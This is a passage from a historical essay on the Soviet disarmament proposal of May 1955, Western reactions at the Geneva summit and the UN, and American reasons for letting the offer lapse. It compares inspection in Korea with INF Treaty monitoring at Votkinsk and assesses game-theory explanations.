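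Inspection was instead being cut back. On 3 May 1955, a week before Moscow offered posts of its own, the commission was proposing to cut the number of ports with teams from five to three on each side and to staff each team from two countries instead of four, according to a letter listed by Dodis (1955), a database of Swiss diplomatic documents. On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it was suspending inspection in the South. Its representative, General Robert Gard, complained that the North had submitted 162 reports on combat material, none of which mentioned aircraft, while his own side had submitted 1,969. The last six fixed teams left their posts between 9 and 12 June.

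Northern violations were the stated reason for the suspension, and the evidence for obstruction is overwhelming, but they weren't the whole reason. Jonsson notes that the American commander had asked for the commission's abolition as early as January 1955 because it hampered his own forces. He also cites the Korean scholar Kim Bo-Young, who sees the suspension as preparation for bringing in more modern weapons. A year after the suspension, the command also renounced the limit on new arms. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State* (1956) records American officials' fear in May of that year that inspection would force the command either to close all but one port of entry, leaving its supplies vulnerable to air attack, or to face constant demands to inspect the others.

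In June the northern side offered to accept a withdrawal if the teams could return to the ports on request. The UN Command refused, which annoyed the British, who thought the offer matched what the allies had just proposed. Washington replied that it could not let inspectors back into the South while the North was in default, according to the State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions*.

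American officials made surprisingly little use of the Korean example in 1955, though it looks like an obvious argument against Moscow's posts. The clearest instance is from the National Security Council meeting of 26 May, where Stassen said that his plan gave the United States and the Soviet Union firm places in the inspection bodies and so rejected "any more Korean-type neutral commissions". His concern was who should do the inspecting, and the working group of 1958 still worried that neutral inspectors might "prove unequal to the task". The lesson about geography, that watching five entry points on a long frontier encourages the other side to open a sixth, applied more directly to the May proposal. On 5 June 1956, five days after the UN Command announced the suspension, the newspaper *Press* warned in *Arms Inspection In Korea* (1956) that any major disarmament programme would need more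 effective guarantees than the armistice had contained.

### The factory gates at Votkinsk and Magna

Fixed posts did eventually work between the two superpowers, when they had much less to monitor. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. The Votkinsk machine-building plant, about 1,000 kilometres east of Moscow, was assembling a permitted intercontinental missile, the SS-25, whose first stage looked like the SS-20's from the outside. Both missiles travelled in sealed canisters, so a satellite photograph of a canister leaving the plant could not show which missile was inside.

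The treaty therefore allowed the United States to monitor the plant's gates around the clock for up to thirteen years. Up to 30 American inspectors lived at the site. They watched the main gate, where missiles left by rail, kept sensors on the other exits and patrolled the perimeter. If a vehicle was too small to hold a banned missile or its longest stage, they did not inspect it further. If it was large enough, they could measure it, weigh it and check inside. They could X-ray a missile in its canister to measure its stages, and could have a canister opened up to eight times a year.

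The Soviet Union received the same rights at a plant in Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II. The United States assembled no missile that resembled a banned one, so Soviet inspectors had less to discover at Magna, and the arrangement served mainly to ensure that both sides bore the burden of inspection.

In March 1990, during a dispute over how to operate the X-ray machine, Soviet staff sent missiles out of Votkinsk without a scan while the inspectors protested. Scanning resumed after the two sides agreed on procedures. The inspectors knew which missiles had left unscanned and on which day, and their government could take the matter up at once, whereas in Korea the Swedes and Swiss often knew only that they had not been shown something.

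Much of the difference comes from what the inspectors had to check. At Votkinsk, they could measure a canister to determine whether it held a banned missile. The teams in Korea had to judge whether a rifle or an aircraft was a fair replacement for one that had worn out, using lists that the host had written. The Votkinsk inspectors also took their own measurements and reported to their own government, with no Polish or Czechoslovak colleague who could block the report.

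The fence mattered just as much, because a missile assembled inside the plant had to come out through a monitored exit, whereas a crate bound for North Korea could cross the Yalu river wherever there was a bridge or a boat. The gates at Votkinsk would not have revealed an SS-20 hidden in a forest before 1988 or built at a secret plant. For those, the treaty relied on data exchanges, short-notice inspections of declared sites, and satellites. In *Working with the Adversary*, a study of nuclear cooperation between great powers, McDonnell (2023) recommends inspection intrusive enough to catch cheating in time but not so intrusive that it becomes intelligence collection. A gate comes close to this, because inspectors learn what leaves the factory but very little about how it is made.

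Both parties to the INF Treaty wanted it to last, at least through the 1990s, while by 1955 neither side in Korea was content to keep its forces within the armistice limits. Good inspection rights would have exposed the North's rearmament sooner but would probably not have prevented it.

The posts Moscow proposed in May 1955 fell between these cases. Unlike in Korea, inspectors could have counted trains without papers from the host. But they would have had to judge what counted as "dangerous concentrations", and a railway junction is not enclosed as a factory is. The closest equivalent to a factory gate on the Soviet western frontier was the change of gauge, where every train bound for Germany had to stop. A large army would have found it hard to avoid posts there if inspectors could look under tarpaulins and military trains had to be announced beforehand. However, inspectors at those posts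 could not have reported on the divisions already stationed further west.

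## How did Western governments respond in 1955?

The Western delegates in the Subcommittee warmly welcomed the May proposal. On 10 May, the day it was made, Jules Moch of France called it "historic" because it repeated earlier Western proposals, and added that "the whole thing looks too good to be true". Two days later James Wadsworth of the United States said he was gratified that ideas the West had long put forward had been "accepted in a large measure by the Soviet Union". The Canadian delegate, Johnson, spoke of "a marked advance", and Anthony Nutting of "an encouraging development and a significant advance". Clemens and Griffiths take all four delegates' remarks from the Subcommittee's verbatim records.

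Moch and Wadsworth were praising Moscow for agreeing with them, so their welcome was somewhat self-congratulatory. Although nobody had promised to sign anything, the welcome put on record that the West regarded much of the Soviet plan as its own, which would make it awkward to object to those parts later.

British officials were more careful in public. A Foreign Office spokesman said on 11 May that the new suggestions needed close study, and that international control had to cover the entire programme and keep every state safe, *Press* reported. NZPA's *Accent On Disarmament At Four-Power Talks* carried an account by the diplomatic correspondent of *The Times*, who by 2 June found a feeling in London that neither side had aggressive intent for the moment and that some disarmament should eventually be possible. He listed British doubts about the inspectors' powers, when they would arrive and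 where they could go. Britain could not accept the demand to close overseas bases as it stood, but he thought a plan linking many issues was in some ways more hopeful than the earlier Soviet demands about bases alone.

### The adjournment of 18 May

The Subcommittee had little time to discuss such doubts. On the day Moscow submitted its plan, the United States, Britain and France invited it to a summit of heads of government. The Western delegations then moved to adjourn the disarmament talks. The Soviet delegation objected that the talks should continue so that the leaders would have the basis of an agreement when they met. The Western majority prevailed, and the talks stopped on 18 May.

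Clemens and Griffiths think the West adjourned because the summit might drastically change the terms of discussion. Nutting told the Commons on 13 June that the Western governments were using the recess to study the proposal in detail (Hansard). Both reasons could be true, but a committee can also study a proposal by questioning the delegate who submitted it, and Nutting himself told MPs that on some points only further discussion would show whether complete agreement was possible.

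He was otherwise encouraging. When a member asked whether Britain would modify the Anglo-French plan of 1954 to get an agreement, he replied that the government's attitude was "not one of rigidity". On 6 July the Labour MP William Warbey asked for the government's policy on the proposal, and Nutting answered that the Western governments were still studying it, according to Hansard (1955).

Shortly before the summit, the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told NATO allies that the three Western powers believed Moscow had advanced on its earlier attitude but questioned its sincerity. He said the political conditions attached to the plan might let the Soviet Union put off the progressive parts indefinitely. He also said that control in the nuclear age meant letting foreigners examine a country's industrial processes, and asked whether the West was ready to give Soviet inspectors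 the same facilities that it demanded for its own. NATO's *Summary Reports of the North Atlantic Council* (1955) record no answer from the French, British and Italian ministers who spoke after him, although all three discussed other parts of the summit agenda.

### Four plans at Geneva

The summit opened in Geneva on 18 July, and the heads of government turned to disarmament on the afternoon of the 21st, after discussing European security. Premier Nikolai Bulganin, who was chairing the session, said that the United States, Britain and France had still not given their views on the May proposal and that he would like to know them. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation at the Geneva Conference* summarises what followed.

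Bulganin had brought a revised version, with several changes that made it easier for the West to accept. He dropped the two-year timetable and the closure of foreign bases. He left out the political declaration that Dulles had just complained about, but still linked disarmament to ending the Cold War by asking the conference to recommend "such a declaration or similar one" to the United Nations. He also removed the statement about secret weapons manufacture, which had been the frankest part of the May text.

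Bulganin also made the plan harder to accept by now asking that the proposed world conference limit the forces of smaller countries to between 150,000 and 200,000 men each. West Germany was planning an army of 500,000 within NATO, two and a half times the higher limit. Clemens and Griffiths call this the most troublesome of his changes and say it was obviously aimed at the German army. He also asked the four powers to promise, before any treaty, not to be the first to use nuclear weapons against any country. Like the Security Council clause in the May plan, this would have barred a nuclear response to an invasion by the Soviet army.

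President Eisenhower did not answer Bulganin's question. He said that no disarmament agreement could be reliable unless inspection covered every part of it, and that American researchers had not yet found a way to make certain that nuclear weapons had been eliminated. He had the impression that many past disarmament proposals were "more sweeping than can be insured by effective inspection". He did not say whose proposals he meant, but the Western plans of that spring had also provided for eliminating nuclear weapons.

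He then made the Open Skies offer. The United States and the Soviet Union would give each other "a complete blueprint" of their military establishments, showing where everything was. Each would also give the other facilities to photograph its territory from the air and take the pictures home to study. The two countries could begin at once, without waiting for a treaty. Meanwhile, the Subcommittee would give priority to studying inspection and could test methods step by step. Once a system proved reliable, the United States would reduce its arms as far as that system could give "assured results".

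In the spring, the Western governments had wanted inspectors in position before each stage of an agreed programme of cuts. Under Eisenhower's approach, governments would instead find out what inspection could do and only then decide which cuts to make. His doubts that inspectors could find nuclear weapons were close to what Moscow had admitted in May, but unlike Moscow, he did not want to promise anything that inspectors could not check.

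Eisenhower's Open Skies proposal at the Geneva summit surprised most of those present, because he and his advisers had agreed to keep it from the rest of the American delegation and from the British and French.

The French premier, Edgar Faure, praised Eisenhower's speech and then proposed a financial scheme. States would publish the size of their forces and their military programmes, in both budgetary and physical terms, and inspectors would check the reports. As governments cut their arms, they would transfer the savings to peaceful purposes. Faure thought that these transfers would automatically penalise cheating. For example, if a government promised to cut its military spending by a billion dollars and pay a quarter of that into a common fund, but secretly kept its army, it would still owe the 250 million dollars on top of the cost of the army.

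The scheme's weakness was its reliance on published figures. Eisenhower had said a few minutes earlier that his government knew of no accounting method that could establish what a state really spent on arms. The penalty would still work without such a method, because the payment depended on what the government had promised rather than its actual budget, but only as long as the government kept paying.

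Anthony Eden, the British prime minister, suggested a joint inspection of the forces facing each other in Europe. Teams appointed by the military commanders would work in a strip of agreed depth on both sides of the line dividing East and West. Eden offered this mainly as a way to gain practical experience of inspecting armaments. It would also have put observers among the divisions already at the front, which control posts inside Russia would have missed.

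| Plan | What governments would open or disclose | Area | Link to disarmament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulganin | Traffic at ports, railway junctions, main roads and airfields | The states concerned | Part of a treaty with force ceilings and a nuclear ban in stages |
| Eisenhower | Military blueprints, and the whole country to aerial cameras | United States and Soviet Union | Cuts come later, as far as tested inspection can verify them |
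| Eden | Forces on both sides of the East-West line | A strip of agreed depth in Europe | None needed; meant to provide practice |
| Faure | Force levels, military programmes and budgets | Participating states | Disclosure first, then cuts, with the savings going to peaceful uses |

According to Clemens and Griffiths, the Western leaders at Geneva objected to static posts but otherwise gave Bulganin no reply, and did not mention the positions they had argued for in the spring. The American record shows that this is slightly overstated. Eden welcomed the May proposal, said it included points that Britain and France had put forward, and hoped the Subcommittee would pursue it soon. He also thought Moscow was right to link disarmament with a reduction in tension, which had made Dulles doubt Moscow's sincerity. But Eden did not discuss figures or dates, and nobody told Bulganin whether the West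 still stood by the force ceilings Moscow had accepted. The leaders referred all four plans to their foreign ministers.

### The reservation of 6 September

The Subcommittee met again in New York on 29 August, after a break of more than three months. The next day the United States presented an outline of how Open Skies would work, which the Soviet Union rejected. Each delegation kept to the position its government had taken at Geneva.

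On 6 September Harold Stassen, who now represented the United States in the Subcommittee, placed a reservation on every disarmament position his government had taken before the summit. He had already described the change at the State Department on 25 August. Because technology was changing, the United States would treat its earlier positions as "reserved and inactive" until it better understood what inspection could do, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, August 25, 1955* (1955). In the same conversation he spoke of panels of experts who would try out inspection methods in limited tests and visit specified sites in each other's countries.

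The United States placed a reservation on its earlier positions, which was milder than withdrawing them because it did not declare them wrong. But after 6 September, the Soviet delegate could accept one of those positions word for word and still not have American agreement to it.

The reservation applied only to American positions, so it did not formally affect the Anglo-French offer of 19 April. But that offer was of little use without the United States, which would have to sign any treaty limiting its forces. The other Western delegates joined Stassen in asking for more research into the difficulties of control that Moscow had raised in May. A Soviet history of the negotiations, published in 1961 and cited by Clemens and Griffiths, describes conflicts among the Western allies in September 1955, though Soviet historians had a strong motive to look for them.

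Western governments had differed in emphasis since at least the April offer. At Geneva, Eden wanted the Soviet proposal taken up soon, while Eisenhower wanted the study of inspection to come first. Faure told the summit that it should not interrupt the Subcommittee's work, and that his plan for publishing military figures was not meant to delay agreement on cuts. These differences did not amount to a split, since both Eden and Faure praised Open Skies within minutes of hearing it.

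### Eisenhower's letter on ground posts

Bulganin wrote to Eisenhower on 19 September that he doubted Open Skies would lead to any reduction in arms, and he objected that it left out other countries. On 7 October, the last day of the Subcommittee's session, the United States offered to extend aerial inspection to other countries, which would have included American bases overseas. The Soviet Union did not accept the offer.

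Eisenhower, who was recovering from a heart attack in Denver, sent Bulganin a short interim reply dated 11 October, *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1955). The White House released it the next day. Most of the letter concerned Eisenhower's own plan. Near the end, he wrote that he had not forgotten Bulganin's proposal for inspection teams at key points in both countries, and that "we could accept that too" if Bulganin felt it would help to create a better spirit.

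No Western leader came closer than Eisenhower to accepting the control posts in 1955, but he offered to take them along with aerial inspection, not in place of it. He later wrote to Bulganin that he had agreed to ground inspection "on the assumption" that Moscow would also agree to inspection from the air. He also separated the posts from the rest of the proposed treaty, since his statement did not commit the United States to cuts in its forces or to a nuclear ban.

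Eisenhower's full reply, dated 1 March 1956, made the gap between the two governments' positions clearer. In *Letter to Nikolai Bulganin, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R*, Eisenhower (1956) again combined the Soviet ground teams with his own plan. If the combined system worked, the United States would be prepared to arrange that future production of nuclear material no longer went into weapons. But he thought it might be difficult to agree on general reductions in armed forces "at this time". He preferred to limit armaments because they were easier to supervise than men, whereas the ceilings Moscow had accepted ten months earlier applied to men.

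### The foreign ministers in November

The four foreign ministers met in Geneva from 27 October to 16 November to continue the summit's work. When they reached disarmament, Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, spent most of his opening speech on Open Skies. He granted that Eisenhower meant well, but said the plan cost too much and would reveal so much that people would be frightened rather than reassured. He then conceded that Moscow might accept aerial inspection as part of a comprehensive disarmament plan. Dulles told Eisenhower that this was some progress, because the Soviet government had never accepted aerial inspection on any terms, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Secretary of State to the Department of State*.

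By mid-November, both governments had said they could accept ground posts and aerial photography together, but they disagreed about the timing. Eisenhower wanted both before any disarmament, while Molotov would allow aerial photography only in the concluding stage of disarmament. The two sides had argued over sequence before, and the ministers did not resolve the new dispute.

Dulles responded on 11 November to the test ban that Moscow had proposed in May. He said the United States would accept restrictions on testing to match any properly safeguarded agreement to limit or eliminate nuclear weapons. This made a test ban depend on a wider agreement, which nobody could reach.

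Four days later Dulles went to Molotov's rooms to tell him that the three Western ministers could not accept the Soviet draft on disarmament. One objection was that the draft seemed to replace the heads of government's instructions to the Subcommittee and hand the matter to the four powers and unnamed "other interested states". Dulles also objected to a passage saying that the two sides had moved closer on banning atomic weapons. He said he did not know that this was true, and that the Soviet position might have moved towards the Western one but there was nothing to show it. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Molotov's Suite, Palais des Nations, Geneva* (1955) records these remarks.

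Six months earlier, Wadsworth had welcomed this kind of Soviet movement towards Western positions on behalf of the United States. The Soviet Union had since dropped some of its terms and added others, but it still accepted the British and French timing for a nuclear ban. It was mostly the United States that had changed, since it now treated the positions the Soviet Union had moved towards as inactive.

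Britain's position had also hardened. On 30 November Warbey asked the foreign secretary, Harold Macmillan, which of the May proposals Britain accepted. Macmillan answered that the West had made its offers only as part of a comprehensive agreement with effective control, which Moscow had not accepted. When Warbey pressed him on what gap remained, he replied that the Soviet government had "never accepted control" and had never made a direct and straightforward proposal for it (Hansard (1955)).

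The condition was genuine, since Britain and France had attached it to their offer in April. The second answer overstated the case, because the May plan had included both control posts and permanent inspectors. Macmillan could fairly have said that these inspectors' powers were too weak and vague, as Nutting had suggested in June.

### The General Assembly and Resolution 914 (X)

In December, the four Western members of the Subcommittee submitted a draft resolution to the First Committee of the United Nations General Assembly and revised it more than once. On 12 December they accepted several Indian amendments because they wanted the widest possible agreement. Under one of these, the Subcommittee would keep working for a comprehensive disarmament plan with the goals the Assembly had set in 1954, as the United Nations' *First Committee, 810th Meeting* (1955), records.

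The Assembly adopted the text on 16 December as Resolution 914 (X), by 56 votes to 7 with no abstentions. It asked the Subcommittee to give priority to early steps to build confidence and to any disarmament that was already feasible with adequate safeguards. As confidence-building steps, it named Eisenhower's plan for blueprints and aerial inspection and Bulganin's plan for control posts at strategic centres. It also asked the Subcommittee to study the Eden and Faure plans and an Indian suggestion for ending nuclear tests.

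The Soviet bloc cast all seven votes against the resolution, even though the text gave priority to the Soviet control posts. Moscow's proposed amendments help explain why. They would have recorded that East and West had moved closer on force levels, the timing of the nuclear ban and the need for effective international control, and would have given the central place to the Soviet plans of May and July. The Western sponsors included none of this in their text. They had taken the control posts from the Soviet plan and paired them with Open Skies, which Moscow had been rejecting since August, while making the force ceilings and the nuclear ban depend on what the Subcommittee might later find feasible.

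In 1955 the four Western governments sponsored a disarmament resolution in the Assembly without the Soviet Union, which had co-sponsored the 1954 resolution with them. By then Moscow had accepted more Western terms than at any time since the war.

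## Why did the United States let the offer lapse?

The United States was already reviewing its disarmament policy when Moscow made its offer. On 19 March 1955, President Eisenhower appointed Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, to re-examine the whole policy in light of new technical problems, according to the chronology held by ICAAD. On 10 May, the Soviet delegation in London accepted several of the West's terms for eliminating nuclear weapons. On 26 May, Stassen advised the US government to stop proposing their elimination.

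### The meeting of 26 May

Stassen presented his plan to the National Security Council. According to the State Department minutes, he began his summary by saying that the United States "should no longer propose the elimination of nuclear weapons". He wanted instead to stop both sides from improving their means of delivering nuclear weapons, and to use inspection to warn of a surprise attack. The first phase would be an agreement between Washington and Moscow alone, lasting five or possibly ten years, and the United States would keep its nuclear arsenal throughout.

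Unlike the old plan, this plan could work even if some bombs stayed hidden, because a state that conceals a few extra weapons gains little while both sides keep large arsenals. When Vice President Nixon pointed out that China would eventually have to join any agreement, Stassen used this reasoning to reply that the Soviet Union might smuggle a few bombs to the Chinese in the first phase, but that this would not matter much while the United States still had its own.

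Eisenhower largely agreed. He too saw little chance of removing the danger through a ban, and he wanted more attention paid to aircraft, submarines and intercontinental missiles. He thought an international commission should have the right to put radar stations anywhere in any country, which went far beyond placing observers at railway junctions. Dulles praised the presentation but said it raised many problems.

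The council was choosing a new American plan, and the minutes of this discussion do not mention the Soviet proposal or record anyone asking what to do about Moscow's acceptance of much of the old plan. Stassen's written report did discuss the proposal, as the political scientist Matthew Evangelista notes. His *Cooperation Theory and Disarmament Negotiations in the 1950s* (1990) gives the fullest argument that Washington did not want a treaty.

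Eisenhower also worried about leaks. If the Russians learned what Washington was considering, he said, they would base their minimum demands on it and press for further concessions. Secrecy was a sensible precaution in bargaining, but it left Soviet diplomats waiting through the early summer for an answer on terms that Washington was preparing to abandon.

### Doubts from the winter

Officials had reached most of these conclusions before the Soviet Union made its proposal in May. On 4 January Dulles met the leaders of the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that made American nuclear weapons. The State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, January 4, 1955* (1955) records General Loper of the Defense Department saying that nobody could account fully for past production of nuclear material. No plan could therefore guarantee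 that the weapons were gone, and he thought it dangerous for the United States to keep saying it wanted to eliminate them. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, agreed that nobody could ever be sure.

The Defense Department's objections went well beyond hidden bombs. According to Robert Bowie, who ran policy planning at the State Department, the Defense paper's position was that no disarmament would serve American security for the foreseeable future. One reason, explained Robert Anderson, the deputy secretary of defense, was that American industry could now switch quickly to making arms but would lose that ability if the country honoured a treaty, whereas a totalitarian state could switch back faster. Loper added that inspection on the necessary scale required a radical change in the Soviet leaders' attitude to the world, and that leaders who had changed that much could show it more easily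 in other ways, such as by agreeing to a treaty restoring Austria's independence.

Moscow signed the Austrian treaty on 15 May, five days after making its disarmament offer. Loper, an American general, had set the treaty as a test in advance, but signing it was unlikely to satisfy him on its own because he had also listed a unified Germany and support for free trade.

Dulles doubted that the United States could work out any disarmament plan with a powerful country it did not trust, but he thought it had to keep trying because its allies expected it to and because the world would take a refusal as a wish to preserve nuclear superiority. Strauss offered a compromise in which both sides would disclose their forces, and inspectors would verify the disclosures, before the United States made any nuclear cuts. He noted that if Moscow refused, it would bear the blame for the lack of progress.

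Loper's paper seemed to suggest designing the detailed plan to be "most unacceptable to the Soviet Union", and Gerard Smith, who handled atomic energy at the State Department, then asked whether the group supported this. Charles Wilson, the secretary of defense, said he "would not buy such an approach" and wanted a fair plan that both countries could accept. Loper said that the services doubted the value of any plan without a change in Soviet intentions, but that this did not justify an insincere one. Some critics have argued that the West designed its inspection demands to be refused. The exchange shows that the idea was being discussed, and that the officials responsible rejected it when asked about it directly.

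The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 236th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1955) records Eisenhower's explanation, on 10 February, of why he had changed his mind. He had once been willing to abolish nuclear weapons without any cut in conventional forces. Before the bomb, he reasoned, American industry had been so far ahead that no enemy could expect to destroy the country, and abolition would have restored much of that safety. He said he would still accept a foolproof system "right this minute", but he was now convinced that nobody could devise one. Disarmament now reminded him of Carthage, which gave up its arms trusting Roman promises and was attacked at once. Dulles replied that waiting for a perfect system also carried grave risks.

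The London talks were due to resume in two weeks, so the council told its delegates to keep supporting the existing American position, with some change of emphasis because of the accumulated stockpiles, and to avoid anything that might prejudice later proposals. George Humphrey, the treasury secretary, said all the United States could do for now was avoid freezing its position. Henry Cabot Lodge, the ambassador to the United Nations, expected the meeting to be largely "a cold war exercise". The council also recommended appointing one person to review the whole subject full time, which led to Stassen's post.

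American delegates therefore spent the spring defending a plan whose central promise the President no longer thought anyone could enforce. This holding position was a poor basis for welcoming a concession, because in May Moscow moved towards what the United States was still saying in public.

### June and July

Stassen wanted what he called the "top two hundred policy-makers" to agree in time for a summit, and he asked the departments to reply within about four weeks. His staff met Dulles and the CIA on 3 June, the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services) on 6 June, and the Atomic Energy Commission on 15 June.

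The Joint Chiefs had already told Wilson that it was most unrealistic to expect any obtainable disarmament agreement with Moscow to be other than "to the serious disadvantage of the security interests of the United States". The State Department's *Memorandum by the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Secretary of Defense* (1954) repeats this passage, which they based on the whole pattern of past Soviet conduct. They wrote to Wilson about Stassen's plan on 16 June 1955, and Wilson sent the President his own memorandum on 28 June. By the next day Dulles had a second draft of a separate paper, according to the list of documents in the State Department's *Review of Basic Disarmament Policy*. The council met on 30 June to consider Stassen's follow-up report.

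In 1982 the Reagan administration still refused to release much of Wilson's memorandum, and the full text appeared only in July 1989, after Evangelista asked for it. Evangelista also contrasts Dulles's views at the 30 June meeting with those of the Defense Department. Eisenhower's administration had no single view of disarmament when he left for Geneva.

The United States still had no agreed disarmament policy by the winter. The State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 274th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1956) records that Stassen introduced new recommendations on 26 January 1956, and that the council also had separate papers from Dulles and the Joint Chiefs. Stassen described his package as a compromise, but Dulles and the Joint Chiefs complained that they could find no evidence of compromise in it, according to *The Illusion of Progress, 1956*, a chapter on that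 year's disarmament policy.

### Which explanation fits?

Fear of hidden stockpiles is the best-documented American motive. Loper, Strauss and Eisenhower all described the danger months before the May proposal, so nobody invented it to escape an unwelcome Soviet acceptance. The Soviet government also admitted in May that states could make bombs in secret.

But this is a reason to drop only the elimination of nuclear weapons, not the ceilings of 1 to 1.5 million men, because an army is much harder to hide than a bomb. The Defense Department had a different objection to ceilings. Loper argued in January that numerical limits would create only a temporary balance, which a totalitarian state could easily upset.

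The unfinished review explains much of the American silence. Stassen was to report again on 1 July, and the government was still divided seven months later. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy, 1955-1956* (Condit 1992), an official history of the Joint Chiefs, indicates that disarmament policy was settled only after the negotiations of 1956 and a further revision of Stassen's plan. Without instructions, the American delegate could accept little. However, the review had been moving away from the May proposal since the first report. If Stassen had won everyone's agreement by 1 July, the United States would have answered sooner but would probably still have rejected a nuclear ban.

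The limits of the control posts are a weaker explanation. Stassen's plan and the Soviet posts had the same main purpose, to warn of surprise attack. American officials had good reason to want far wider access than Moscow was offering, but a government in that position can ask for more posts, or for radar beside them. Eisenhower told Premier Bulganin in October that he could accept the Soviet ground teams along with his own aerial plan. The limited access also does not explain why the United States set aside its earlier positions on everything else.

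West German rearmament mattered to Washington, and it probably made the Soviet terms less attractive without deciding the outcome. West Germany had joined NATO on 9 May, the day before the Soviet offer, and Stassen told the council that the future level of German and Japanese arms was an important aspect of his plan. But in the minutes of 4 January, 10 February and 26 May, nobody argues that a treaty must wait until the Germans have an army. The May proposal also left the size of that army to a later conference. Moscow did not ask for a limit low enough to block German plans until July, when American policy had already changed.

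The remaining possible reason is the American nuclear lead, on which the administration had built its military strategy by 1955. Under the policy known as the New Look, the United States held down the cost of its forces and relied on the threat of massive nuclear retaliation. Condit describes how General Matthew Ridgway, the army's chief of staff, opposed both the strategy and its cuts to the army. Eisenhower did not reappoint him, and he retired on 30 June, the day the council discussed Stassen's report. The President kept Admiral Arthur Radford and General Nathan Twining, who supported the New Look. A nuclear ban would have removed the weapons this strategy depended on, though the same treaty would also have cut the Soviet army they were meant to deter.

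Stassen's plan openly protected the American nuclear lead. He told the council that the United States would be "retaining during this period our great nuclear capability". Eisenhower's remarks in February suggest that he saw the arsenal largely as insurance against cheating. Anderson and Loper also thought a treaty would have disadvantages unrelated to hidden bombs.

### Prisoners' Dilemma or Deadlock?

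Evangelista's argument depends on this difference. He uses game theory, which represents a negotiation as a set of choices and ranks the possible results for each side. Most arms control theorists had assumed that the superpowers were in a Prisoners' Dilemma. In the table below, 4 is a government's best result and 1 is its worst. The first number in each pair is for the United States and the second is for the Soviet Union.

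| Prisoners' Dilemma | Soviet Union limits its arms | Soviet Union keeps arming |
|---|---|---|
| **United States limits its arms** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States keeps arming** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Washington scores higher by arming, whatever Moscow does. It gets 4 instead of 3 if Moscow limits its arms, and 2 instead of 1 if Moscow doesn't. The same is true for Moscow, so both arm and each gets 2, although a treaty would have given each of them 3. Both governments want the treaty, but the temptation to cheat and the fear that the other side will cheat stop them from agreeing to it.

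The only difference in Deadlock is that a government prefers an arms race to a treaty that both sides keep. In the textbook version both players have this preference, but one such player is enough to prevent agreement. In the next table, only the American ranking has changed.

| Deadlock on the American side | Soviet Union limits its arms | Soviet Union keeps arming |
|---|---|---|
| **United States limits its arms** | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
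| **United States keeps arming** | 4, 1 | 3, 2 |

Both sides arm again, so an outside observer would see the same outcome. But the United States now scores 3 when both sides arm and would score only 2 under a treaty, so it has no reason to seek one.

The usual remedies work only in the first game, the Prisoners' Dilemma. One of them is tit-for-tat, which the political scientist Robert Axelrod made famous in the 1980s. A player using it cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. If Moscow plays tit-for-tat for ten rounds of the Prisoners' Dilemma, the United States scores 30 points by always limiting its arms. If it always arms, it scores 4 in the first round and 2 in each of the other nine, for a total of 22. Restraint is therefore the better choice, as long as neither side knows which round will be the last. In the second game, constant restraint earns the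 United States 20 points and constant arming earns it 31, so it does better by arming even if Moscow consistently rewards restraint and punishes arming.

The other remedy is GRIT, short for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, which the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed around 1960. One side announces a small concession, carries it out on schedule and invites the other to respond. If no response comes, it makes several more, while keeping enough strength to defend itself. Tit-for-tat would stop after the first rebuff, but GRIT continues on the assumption that the obstacle is mistrust, and that an opponent who sees every friendly act as a trick needs repeated evidence to the contrary. Dulles looked like such an opponent. The political scientist Ole Holsti, whom Evangelista cites, had found that Dulles tended to treat Soviet conciliation as a sign of weakness.

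Evangelista regards the talks of the mid-1950s as a critical case for both theories. By May 1955, he argues, the two sides were close to agreement on the main terms of a treaty. In a Prisoners' Dilemma, a Soviet move as large as the May proposal should have brought an American one in return, but none came. He reads the declassified American papers as showing that the United States did not favour an agreement at the time. He concludes that the game was Deadlock, in which Washington could propose a plan while Moscow was refusing it but did not want the treaty that would follow if Moscow accepted.

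Evangelista argues that tit-for-tat misses the pressures for arming that come from inside a government, because it treats a state as a single player with one set of preferences. GRIT locates the obstacle in the minds of individual leaders, but even if Soviet concessions had changed Dulles's opinion of Moscow, the Joint Chiefs and the Defense Department would still have had their own reasons to oppose a treaty. Evangelista therefore wants theorists to study how coalitions within a government shape the way it bargains abroad.

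### Changing a plan that nobody can verify

The best reply to Evangelista is that a government can revise its plan in good faith, without changing its aims, once it sees that the plan cannot be verified. The United States first proposed to eliminate nuclear weapons when there were few of them and inspectors might have traced all the material. By 1955 growing inventories were making inspection harder every year, as Bowie remarked that January.

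The first payoff table shows why this is difficult to tell apart from Deadlock. When nobody can find hidden bombs, a government that signs a treaty gets 3 if the other side complies and 1 if it cheats. If the government puts the chance of cheating at *p*, its expected payoff from signing is 3(1 − *p*) + 1*p*, or 3 − 2*p*, compared with 2 from an arms race. It should therefore refuse to sign whenever *p* is above one half, even though it would prefer a treaty that both sides kept. A score of 1 is probably too generous for a country that has destroyed its last bomb while its rival has kept fifty. If that result scores −17 instead, the expected payoff falls to 3 − 20*p*, and a 5 percent chance of cheating is enough to make refusal reasonable.

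A government that refuses to sign only because it fears cheating behaves exactly like one in Deadlock, which would refuse even if cheating were impossible. In February, Eisenhower said in a secret meeting, where he had no foreign audience to impress, that he would accept a foolproof system at once. That places him in the first table, with a high estimate of the risk. Anderson's worry about industry belongs in the second table, because the United States would have lost its ability to rearm quickly even if Moscow had kept every promise. The Joint Chiefs' 1954 memorandum could fit either table, since they expected a bad agreement but gave past Soviet conduct as the reason.

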